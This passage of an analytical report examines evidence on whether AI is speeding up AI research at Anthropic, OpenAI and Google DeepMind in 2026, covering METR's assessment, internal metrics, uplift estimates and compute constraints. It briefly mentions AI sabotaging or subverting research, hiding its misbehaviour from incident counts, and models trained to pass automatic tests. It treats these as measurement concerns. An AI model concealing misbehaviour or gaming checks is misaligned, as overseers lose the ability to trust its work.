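The loop should produce better algorithms, but human researchers have always produced them too. Kaplan's figures therefore narrow down where the speedup came from but don't show who or what caused it.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Here he means compute for experiments, and METR's statement about training compute does not cover that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more experimental compute for them. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

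software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour while compute stays on its old path, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its experimental compute, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. If 80 percent of the extra labour came from AI, AI's share of the speedup would be 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half and says the result does not depend on this formula.

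Purchased chips count as an outside input here, because the question is whether progress would keep speeding up if hardware stopped growing. This holds even if the company bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster. For a sales forecast, it might be right to count the gains from those chips as caused by AI. On Tadepalli's account, the purely algorithmic loop was weaker in 2026 than METR's 80 percent suggests, and a limit on experimental compute would slow it down.

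### The redactions

Outsiders can examine at least part of METR's estimate of the acceleration, as dprkay did. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, so outsiders cannot examine that one. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, still reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

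Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. The removed material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying they protected commercially sensitive details, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks a redacted report is much better than none, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold such evidence while announcing that AI may soon double its pace of progress.

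Some details of the process also affect how much weight to give METR's judgement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this itself.

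Publishing all the redacted evidence might not end the dispute. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. But publication would let people with rival explanations test them on the same data. Tadepalli, for example, would no longer have to infer how fast experimental compute had grown.

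### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speedup of its own, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

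This is evidence against the view that AI assistance by itself doubles the pace of a leading laboratory, because Google had capable models and used them heavily. Its models may have been less useful for research than Anthropic's, or its staff may have benefited less from them. Anthropic's speedup may also owe more to other causes than METR thinks. The two companies' indices are built on different benchmarks, so comparing their slopes can't settle the question.

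A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He made the remark in an interview, without measurements to support it, and may have been describing newer models than the October report did.

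The remark and the October report can both be right. Suppose ideas had become so much harder to find that progress would have slowed by 30 percent without AI, but AI made research 1.43 times as productive. Since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1, the index would keep rising in a straight line. AI would then be a major factor in the company's progress even though that progress wasn't accelerating. A steady pace therefore doesn't show that AI contributes nothing, and comparing Anthropic's current pace with its earlier one could understate AI's contribution.

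Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to question whether benchmark gains carry over to real research. He compares the task length that benchmark trends imply with the length AI managed in the two companies' own work, both at an 80 percent success rate. For 1 September 2026, the benchmark extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

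The levels are not really comparable, because real requests can be vague or impossible to fulfil, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. The trend matters more for detecting acceleration. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. Another objection he lists is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, which he could not test because Anthropic had not published similar data.

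### Counting discoveries

If benchmarks are suspect, researchers can instead count what people discover with AI. In an August 2026 METR note, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Developers can't tune a model to a list of discoveries as easily as to a benchmark, and the records often begin before language models existed, which provides a baseline.

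Counts of discoveries can mislead, as case counts in an epidemic can when testing increases. If twice as many people search for software flaws, they will probably find more, even if none of them works faster. People may also turn to easy problems that were previously ignored, in which case a doubled count overstates the progress. A faster rate of discovery in mathematics would show that AI had become useful to mathematicians, which is only indirectly relevant to AI research. Algorithms are the closest of the three to the loop, since better ones can make the next model cheaper to train.

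Another METR note, from April 2026, classified contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, by whether people or AI agents had made them. The contributions can be attributed directly because each one is public and has an author. A company could classify its internal list of improvements the same way, though the share credited to AI would depend on how it counted an idea that a person had and an AI implemented.

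### Why the measurements are getting worse

Benchmarks lose precision as models approach the top scores. In the ECI's formula, a model's capability depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of success to its chance of failure. Going from 50 to 51 percent on a benchmark raises that logarithm by 0.04, while going from 97 to 98 percent raises it by 0.42, about ten times as much. A few badly written questions therefore make little difference in the middle of the range, but near the top they can change a model's estimated capability by as much as months of real progress would. METR noted that models were increasingly close to the top scores on the benchmarks used for the AECI.

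The time horizon has the same weakness. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra notes that there were few long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

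Kinniment and colleagues added new tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks whose answers could be checked, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the result did not surprise him.

Open-ended tasks are also much harder to grade. Someone has to read each answer, and graders may disagree or change their standards from one year to the next. Automatic grading keeps the standard fixed, but it can be the wrong standard. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. If that share stayed at half, correcting for it would lower the curve without changing its slope. If the share grew as companies trained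 harder against automatic tests, the curve would rise faster than useful capability did.

### What would separate the explanations

The rival explanations agree about most of the data from 2026 and disagree about what comes next.

| Explanation | What further data should show |
|---|---|
| A single jump at Mythos | Newer models return to the old slope, and the estimated speedup shrinks |
| Reinforcement learning arriving late | Anthropic's steeper line stays straight, and companies that adopted the method earlier show no second break |
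| Tuning to benchmarks | The speedup is missing on new tasks that developers have never seen |
| More experimental compute | Progress slows when spending on experiments stops growing faster |
| AI speeding up research | Research stays faster with staff and compute held constant, and gains again with each better model |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. In METR's account, other factors start the acceleration, and AI becomes the cause of most of it during 2026. If so, the trend line should bend a second time, as the effect of the new training method levels off and the effect of AI keeps growing.

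Kaplan's article includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which could be used to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so reinforcement learning, which comes later, does not affect it. If loss had kept to its old trend while the ECI began rising faster, the cause would probably lie in the later stage. If loss also began falling faster, reinforcement learning could not be the whole explanation. Neither result would show how much AI had helped, since AI can contribute to both stages.

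Another test would be to compare companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had strong coding agents by 2026. If the agents were the main cause of faster progress, OpenAI should show a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024, and Google's index should start to rise faster. An acceleration at Google in 2027 would be much stronger evidence for Kavukcuoglu's remark than the remark alone. But companies watch one another closely, so a new training method could spread between them at the same time as better agents and produce the same pattern.

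An experiment could separate AI's effect from other causes of faster progress. METR did this on a small scale in a randomised comparison of two Claude models, which found a 1.8-fold speedup. Hiring and extra chips can't explain the speedup, because the two groups differed only by chance and by the model they used. The same comparison between whole research teams would show how much of such a speedup carries over to developing the next model.

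Without such experiments, analysts will have to wait for a speedup to appear in the capability trend. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, a further speedup of 50 percent would add about 14.5 points a year, roughly as much as the doubling in the earlier worked example. With monthly readings of the same quality, analysts would again need around six months to distinguish it from noise.

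## Whether indicators inside the laboratories track the speed of research

A capability trend shows a speedup only after a company has trained and tested the models that benefit from it. In a note from July, METR (2026) therefore calls the trend a lagging metric of AI's contribution to research. Researchers change how they work months earlier, and a company can see the change in its records of code, spending and working time. Indicators drawn from these records give early warning only if they track the speed of research. Most of the published ones track the amount of AI use much more closely.

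### Fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track.

| What the metrics show | Metrics |
|---|---|
| What AI could do in research | Tests on research tasks; controlled trials of people, AI and mixed teams |
| How much of the research AI does | Staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; researchers' use of time; headcount; division of compute; capital share of spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
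| How fast AI is improving | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of capability |
| Whether people keep control | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; incidents of AI subverting research |

Scores on research tasks change earliest, but these tests have the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, and some answers may have leaked into the training data. Controlled trials compare people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone on the same tasks. If people working with AI stopped doing better than AI alone, people would no longer be adding anything to that kind of work. But skilled participants are expensive, and results are hard to compare from year to year because each trial recruits different people.

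The capital share, meaning the percentage of research spending that goes on compute, is easy to calculate from a company's accounts but ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on research compute, a capital share of 75 percent. Spending another $1 billion on a bigger training run raises the share to 80 percent, though AI does no more of the research than before. Breaking compute down by use removes much of the ambiguity. If AI is taking over research, the company should be spending more on running models internally, especially relative to what its customers use. This breakdown is probably the most informative of the seven metrics of how much research AI does, but Chan and colleagues also rate it among the most commercially sensitive.

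Records of how researchers spend their time measure the work more directly. Software could sort what appears on a researcher's screen into coding, designing experiments, reviewing AI output and so on. A steady shift towards directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, although the software would miss time spent thinking and staff might object to it. Headcount is the weakest of the seven indicators because a company could keep hiring almost until it no longer needed researchers. AI may make each researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job.

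Only the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability measures progress directly, and it doesn't show whether AI caused the progress. Other metrics measure control over AI rather than progress. The most useful of these is the rate of defects in random samples of AI's work, though tracking it takes a lot of effort. Incident counts are the least reliable, because a low count could mean that AI seldom misbehaved or that it hid its misbehaviour well.

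Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag too, because they record automation that has already happened. The metrics may also change little while research speeds up sharply. Under Amdahl's law, research can go 20 times as fast if AI does 95 percent of the work instantly, and 100 times as fast if it does 99 percent, so the pace could quintuple while AI's share of the work rose by only 4 percentage points.

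### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the November update.

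| Company | Figure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Merged code per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research and development work "led" by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
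| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Unaided success on tasks that take people 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Unaided success on tasks that take people 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

Anthropic's two code figures are not quite consistent. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent amounts to 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Yet one employee reported having written no code for about five months. The remainder probably includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that was not recorded as Claude's. Anthropic says its leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

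Neither figure measures research. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that reviewing the new code has become a bottleneck. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

The 26 percent figure tracks research more closely, because Claude counts as "leading" a task only if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by how long people would spend on them. But it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so a new model could change the ratings as well as the work being rated.

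### Testing OpenAI's numbers

An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running. Failed attempts count in full, and four agents working in parallel for two hours count as one day. If a new model did the same tasks in half the time, the figure would fall from 3.1 agent workdays to 1.55 with no loss of research.

Spending has a similar problem, since researchers who switch to a more expensive model spend more even if they ask for the same work. Still, it shows how much the company thinks the agents are worth. At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. OpenAI's real costs are presumably below its list prices, but it gave up revenue if it could have sold that computing power to customers. The heaviest users cost up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

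In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power has grown substantially since then, so researchers could have run more experiments without any help from AI. The number could also have risen because they ran smaller experiments.

Success rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents, which makes them a weaker measure than they appear. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of clearly specified tasks and 20 percent of vague ones. If clearly specified tasks make up 10 percent of the total, the overall success rate is 24 percent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and that share rises to 65 percent, the success rate rises to 46 percent, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI reported almost exactly this rise for tasks of two to four hours, and acknowledged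 that its mix of tasks had changed. A company could separate improvements in its agents from changes in the mix of tasks by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A researcher who needs both kinds of work done can't go much faster than the slower one allows.

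How often people have to intervene is a better indicator of whether the loop could close without them. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. A falling rate would show that agents need less help, provided people kept checking their work as carefully as before. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced.

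OpenAI also noticed that researchers were posting fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help, a side effect that nobody had set out to measure. As far as the company knew, they weren't asking people elsewhere. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This kind of evidence is harder to inflate than a count of code because nobody gains from asking fewer questions, but it only covers troubleshooting.

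### Developers who felt faster and were slower

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. As Kwa recounts, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent, when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent on average. The trial is still a good reason to distrust developers' impressions, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI makes anyone in late 2026, because the developers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some had little experience with AI tools.

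METR announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design of the experiment because developers so strongly preferred working with AI that it could no longer measure how much AI sped them up by randomly withholding it. Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the rest 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the faster half refuses to do tasks without AI, METR will measure a speedup of only 1.2 times.

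A trial that requires people to work without AI fails when the uplift from AI becomes large, which is when a warning would be most useful. Comparing two models, as METR later did with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, largely avoids this problem because everyone can use AI.

### What staff report

Self-reported uplift ranges from about 2 to about 12.

| Who answered | When | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
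| Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR | March 2026 | About 2 |
| 130 members of Anthropic's research teams (median) | March 2026 | About 4 |
| Anthropic staff, informally, about internal models | By November 2026 | About 12 |

The figures come from different people using different models, so they don't show that uplift rose sixfold in eight months. The questions may also have differed, and the wording can greatly change the answer. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day on core research, which AI makes 1.5 times as fast, and the other half getting AI to build dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 86 hours without AI, so the researcher could truthfully report an uplift of nearly 11. But nobody would have spent 80 hours on those dashboards. If they are worth about as much as another four hours of AI-assisted research, the whole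 day is worth 12 hours of unassisted research, and the uplift is 1.5.

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog objects that asking how much AI speeds up people's current work, or what fraction of it AI does, ignores how AI changes what people work on. Anthropic's March survey tried to avoid this problem by asking about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. The company still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4, partly because METR's research had shown that developers overestimate it. The estimate of a 9 percent uplift per ECI point, which put the loop below its threshold, starts from this survey.

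In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that was the most they would give up, the remaining 60 percent must be able to do the whole team's work with the agents, or about 1.7 times as much work per person. This calculation assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size, and the answer also depends on which tools respondents imagined having if they kept their full team.

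Surveys may be better at showing how uplift changes than how large it is. If respondents always reported twice their true uplift, a rise in their answers from 4 to 8 would still mean that uplift had doubled. The bias may not stay constant, though. Chan and colleagues note that new tools can seem more useful than they are, and that people who get used to a tool may stop noticing how much it helps.

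### From eightfold code to researcher uplift

Kwa's calculation starts from merged code and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. It treats research as the product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The weight β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumes β is one half, so eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

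This formula assumes a particular value for how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of values. A value of 0 would mean that code can't replace other work at all, and higher values in the table mean that it can do so more easily.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
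| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the top row, AI makes coding so fast that researchers spend most of their day on other work, and the time they save raises their output. In the bottom row, AI speeds up coding much less, but researchers do almost nothing else. The uplift is nearly the same in both rows because M is 8, which happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), the value at which this assumption matters least. The share of time researchers originally spent on coding matters much more. A share of 30 percent gives an uplift of 1.9, and 70 percent gives 4.3.

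The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces an eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction for length.

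Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for instance, used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. If three quarters of the new code were worthless, the simple formula would give an uplift of only 1.4. The calculation also assumes that researchers spend their time on whatever helps research most, but some may write more code because AI has made it more fun.

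Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. The calculation still gives some evidence against the idea that other work strictly limits research. If researchers could use code only in fixed proportion to their other work, and coding had taken half their time, they could at most have doubled their code output. An eightfold increase rules out such a fixed proportion, unless much of the code is of little use.

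### From doubled progress to researcher uplift

Cotra works in the opposite direction, assuming that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic and calculating the labour needed to produce that pace.

Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. The growth of training compute hadn't sped up, so algorithms had to account for all of the extra progress. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to two units and training compute still contributes half a unit, algorithms must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms instead used to contribute two thirds of the progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times as fast.

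Better algorithms in turn require labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives these equal weight:

speedup of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows only as fast as before, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, while the human workforce grows no faster than before.

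An uplift of 10 in this sense means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. This is a stronger claim than saying there are ten times as many researchers, because larger teams have to coordinate and often can't divide up a problem.

The assumption that experimental compute stayed on its old path carries most of the result, and Tadepalli disputes it.

| Algorithms' share of past progress | Experimental compute relative to its old path | Labour needed to double progress |
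|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 9 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 6.3 |
| Nearly all | 1 | About 4 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 3.1 |
| Nearly all | 2 | About 2 |

None of these rows includes the adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress favours the rows with "nearly all".

Cotra observes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic staff report informally. The match adds little support for the figure of 10, because people are known to overestimate their own uplift and Cotra's range without the last adjustment is 4 to 9.

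Kwa's and Cotra's results are hard to reconcile. In Kwa's formula, eight times as much code produces a tenfold uplift only if AI has also made researchers' other work 12.5 times as productive. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Kwa used second-quarter data and Cotra used a speedup measured through October. But even if code per engineer had doubled again by then, other work would still need to be more than six times as productive. More experimental compute, or causes of the speedup other than AI, would explain the gap more easily.

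### Direct tests of research skill

A company can also test a new model's research skills before anyone relies on it. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Because the test stays the same, it shows clearly that models have improved. But the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and real training code has much less room for improvement.

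Anthropic has also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Each model received the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

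Those percentages overstate how often the models would beat the researcher in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. On an equal mix of both kinds, Mythos Preview would have won about 40 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

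In a longer test, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment suggests that agents can already do much of the research once someone has found a problem whose solutions can be clearly scored.

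Public contests let outsiders watch for the same skills. In an April analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) found four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 that were credited to both an AI agent and a person. All four agents were specialised systems built by teams working on automated research, and METR judged their contributions relatively shallow. Early records had mostly come from changes to the model's architecture, while more of the recent ones came from low-level code and from the optimizer, which adjusts the model during training.

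The contest would give a clearer signal if agents began to set records alone or contribute new architectures as well as refinements. But it covers only the first stage of training, for a very small model, and contributors may not always mention that they used AI.

### Which indicators to watch

The table puts the indicators roughly in the order in which they would move.

| Indicator | When it moves | How easily it misleads | Who can see it |
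|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skill | Before staff use a model | Moderately, because tests are tidier than research | Companies, and everyone for public contests |
| Randomised comparison of two models | Within weeks of a new model | Least, if the tasks resemble real research | Companies and evaluators they invite |
| Agent runtime and spending | As soon as staff use a model | Very, because waste counts as use | Companies, which sometimes publish it |
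| Success and intervention rates | Within months | Moderately, because easier tasks look like better agents | Companies, which sometimes publish them |
| Merged code | Within months | Very, because much of it may have little value | Companies, which sometimes publish it |
| Staff surveys | Whenever a company asks | Very for the level, less for the trend | Companies, which sometimes publish them |
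| Division of compute | Within months | Moderately, because market conditions affect it too | Companies, with rough estimates by outsiders |
| Headcount | Perhaps only near full automation | Very, because it may rise first | Everyone, roughly, from public profiles |

Randomised comparisons are the best of these indicators because they give early results and show cause and effect. Spending and the amount of code written are poor measures of research speed on their own, but a sudden rise in either would be a good reason to run a comparison at once.

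Merged code can also be used to check how much warning an internal indicator can give. Code per engineer at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, and 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. Kwa's simple formula converts these figures into researcher uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, those uplifts would mean that AI was speeding up research as a whole by factors of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. METR's November assessment implies that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.7. Outsiders could have calculated the estimates from code by the end of June, four months before METR's assessment.

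The close agreement is partly luck, since coding shares between 30 and 70 percent give factors between 1.4 and 2.2 for the second quarter. The code figures came before METR's assessment but after the speedup had begun. Anthropic's capability index had started rising faster in October 2025, when the same calculation would have given a factor of about 1.3, which would have alarmed few people.

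## Whether compute, money and harder problems hold the loop back

Sceptics and believers mostly agree that AI now helps to build better AI, but they disagree about whether the loop will stay too weak to sustain itself. Sceptics expect harder problems and shortages of compute and money to offset most of each gain, while believers expect the AI workforce to grow faster than these obstacles. If the sceptics are right, missing a warning would do little harm.

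### The case for damping

In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures give. The gap closes if labour makes up only a third of research effort, because an uplift of 2 to 4 then gives a strength of 0.09 to 0.19.

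Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came five weeks after he wrote, weakens his claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. It weakens his estimate of the loop's strength less, because a company can double its pace while the loop is still below its threshold.

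In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI is good at improving a number through rapid trial and error, but that researchers make their larger advances by studying data, forming hunches and taking risks on big training runs. For example, while working on a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by incrementally raising a score.

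Lambert also expected rising costs to slow progress. Each new ability costs more than the last, and companies are too short of chips to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of them freely. He expected each change to matter less as systems add search, memory and other tools.

A commenter replied that forecasts of very large speedups already assume AI that is better than people at all of research, including the messy parts, and that automating coding alone would make research perhaps three times as fast. The disagreement is therefore about how long it will take to get from automated coding to automated research. Lambert predicted no obvious acceleration. Anthropic's doubled pace on benchmarks is evidence against this, though those benchmarks mostly test the kind of work he expected AI to do well.

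### More researchers with the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each design one experiment a week, and enough chips to run 100 experiments a week. AI then increases its research labour tenfold. The laboratory can now design 1,000 experiments a week but still run only 100. The extra labour adds nothing if every discovery takes one design and one run, but it speeds up research if the laboratory can use it to pick the best 100 designs or to find tests that need less compute.

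The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, labour and compute work only in fixed proportion, as in the first case. If σ is above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how many times faster research goes if labour grows and experimental compute doesn't, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
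|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 |

The last three rows are too close to tell apart with noisy data when labour has only doubled, but they differ by a factor of more than 100 when it has grown a thousandfold. So a company could measure its current speedup accurately and still not know whether a chip shortage would soon stop it.

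Whitfill and Wu worked out what σ implies for a runaway driven by software alone. They used the two exponents of the Jones model, φ for existing efficiency and λ for research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. If σ is above 1, a runaway requires φ + λ to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is the same except that λ is multiplied by labour's weight. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, which they find implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause a runaway without AI.

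For example, suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and labour's weight is 0.55. If σ is above 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.7, or 1.2, and progress keeps accelerating. If σ is 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.7, or about 0.89, and progress slows.

The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first model, σ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.

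Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Chips became cheaper, but an experiment close to full scale became much more expensive. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra labour adds nothing.

Whitfill and Wu could not establish which model was right, and their data are weak. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the error were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption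 also fixes the number of full-scale experiments a company can run, while the second model requires that number to vary.

Training compute could be a limit too, even if experiments are cheap. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a company has enough training compute to exploit them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

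### Harder problems, data and slow training runs

Both sides accept that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The doublings continued for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. AI could supply extra researchers much faster than universities can train them.

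Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the fullest reply to the case for damping. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the returns to research, in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified.

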